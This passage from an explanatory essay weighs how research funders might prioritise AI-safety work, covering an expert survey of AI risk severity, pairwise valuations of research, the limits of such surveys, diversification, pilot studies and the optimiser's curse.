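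*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had far more participants, with 272 experts rating 24 AI risks in late 2025. The project, hosted by MIT, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers.

Experts rated the severity of each of 24 risks over five years from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If organisations carried on as usual, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks each had an average severity of 3.49, and concentration of power had an average of 3.47. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical safeguards in place, five risks remained above 10%.

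Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. A bigger problem for a research funder is that the study ranks the risks, not the value of researching them. Suppose one risk has an expected loss of 100 units, and the best response is the same whatever researchers find. Another has an expected loss of 20, but two responses are nearly tied and the wrong one would double the loss. Research on the larger risk is worth nothing, while research on the smaller one may be worth a lot.

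MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* also shows how much safeguards would reduce each risk's severity. This is closer to what a funder needs because it measures how much acting on a risk would help, but it doesn't measure the value of research.

### Comparing finished research

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) reports how six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, compared the value of 15 works. The works ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent an hour or two using a program that showed two works at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

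The participants ranked the works in broadly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. One person's values covered about five orders of magnitude, so the best work was over 100,000 times as valuable as the worst. Another's covered more than 12, a ratio of several trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's comparisons of neighbouring works implied that one work was 400 times (2 × 100 × 2) as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. Gavin Leech paid particular attention to consistency, but one of his ratios was 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another. Some participants were unsure whether "value" meant total value, the difference a work had made, or a share of the credit.

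Sempere had hoped that the averages could become a standard unit for judging new projects, but he ended up more sceptical. The participants were valuing finished works, which should be easier to value than proposals. But they had little time, and he thinks they would have been more consistent if they had had more. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* explores how to combine such ratios statistically. That can reduce random error, but it can't show whether the person whose estimates spanned five orders of magnitude or the one whose estimates spanned 12 is closer to the truth.

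### Whether such surveys change decisions

Critics often object that funders rarely move money because of these surveys. Many respondents have no settled number and invent one when asked, so a funder who already has a view can reasonably keep it. A survey can also come out too late to inform a funding decision. O'Brien and colleagues mention a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI-safety research, that offered $40 million across 21 areas. The call closed in April 2025, a month before their survey came out.

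The objection is reasonable, but a survey is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it seldom changes funding decisions. A survey with a 5% chance of moving $10 million into work that does 20% more good is worth as much as $100,000 of ordinary grants. It may be most useful for revealing specific disagreements. If one reviewer estimates a project's gain at 50 units and another at 5,000, a funder can ask them why before deciding, and that conversation may be more useful than the average of their estimates.

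### Ranking, diversifying or running pilots

A funder could rank the areas explicitly and give its whole budget to the top one. This lets others criticize every assumption behind the ranking, and it works well when the leader is far ahead, such as when one project would inform an urgent decision and nobody would read the other. It works badly for the two projects in the opening table because their order depends on a guess about a single entry.

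Another response is to diversify by spreading money over several areas. The better arguments for this are that returns diminish and that some studies are worth more together. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify it. Investors diversify because they would accept a lower average return to avoid a large loss, but a foundation that only wants to do the most good on average should fund the area with the highest adjusted estimate, however uncertain it is.

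How much to diversify depends on the size of the funder. Suppose two areas have each received $100 million and have logarithmic returns, and a given percentage increase in funding does 50% more good in one than in the other. A funder with less than $50 million should put it all in the better area, because an extra dollar will still do more good there than in the other. A funder with $200 million should put $140 million in the better area and $60 million in the other. Small funders can therefore specialise even if the field as a whole should diversify.

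Some funders also diversify because they distrust their own estimates. In a comment on *The best cause will disappoint you*, someone from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving wrote that the optimiser's curse was one reason to like "worldview diversification", which divides money between fundamentally different views of what matters. Another reader quoted an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, for limiting the influence of any highly uncertain perspective. A shaky claim that one area is 100,000 times as promising as another would then count for no more than a claim that it is ten times as promising. Such a limit protects a funder from an extreme estimate that is wrong, but it would also make the funder give too little weight to one that is correct.

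Small pilot studies can replace some guesswork with evidence. Suppose a foundation has $10 million. A data-collection area reliably yields 5 units per million dollars, and a conceptual area is equally likely to yield 8 or 1, an average of 4.5. Without a pilot, the foundation should put everything into data collection and expect 50 units. It could instead spend $1 million on a conceptual pilot, which yields 4.5 units on average, and then decide where to put the other $9 million.

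| How often the pilot correctly identifies the area's yield | Expected total, in units |
|---|---|
| No pilot | 50 |
| 55% | 49.5 |
| 60% | 50.4 |
| 70% | 53.6 |
| 100% | 63 |

The pilot is worth running if it is even moderately informative, but it may not be that informative if valuable results are rare. Suppose one $1 million project in ten produces a breakthrough in a good conceptual area, and one in a hundred does in a poor area. A foundation that starts with 50% credence that the area is good should lower it only to 48% after one failed project. Ten failures would use up the entire $10 million and still leave a credence of 28%.

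*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a related case, in which a failed attempt may mean either that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard. The best search in this model alternates between new approaches and ones the searcher had abandoned. A funder should therefore hesitate to close a whole area just because its first project failed.

The best result from a set of pilots also tends to be an overestimate, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. If a foundation runs five pilots in areas that are equally good and equally hard to measure, the best result will be too high by about 1.2 standard deviations of the measurement error on average. Before expanding the pilot with the best result, the foundation should adjust that result downwards or repeat the pilot.

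Pilot projects suit capability testing and other areas where results come quickly and often. For conceptual work, a funder can pay for several short projects, anonymize the outputs, and ask reviewers whether each one would change a specific decision. This tests whether the work is persuasive and usable within months, but not whether its arguments are right, so a funder who relies on it will tend to reward conceptual work that reviewers are already inclined to agree with.
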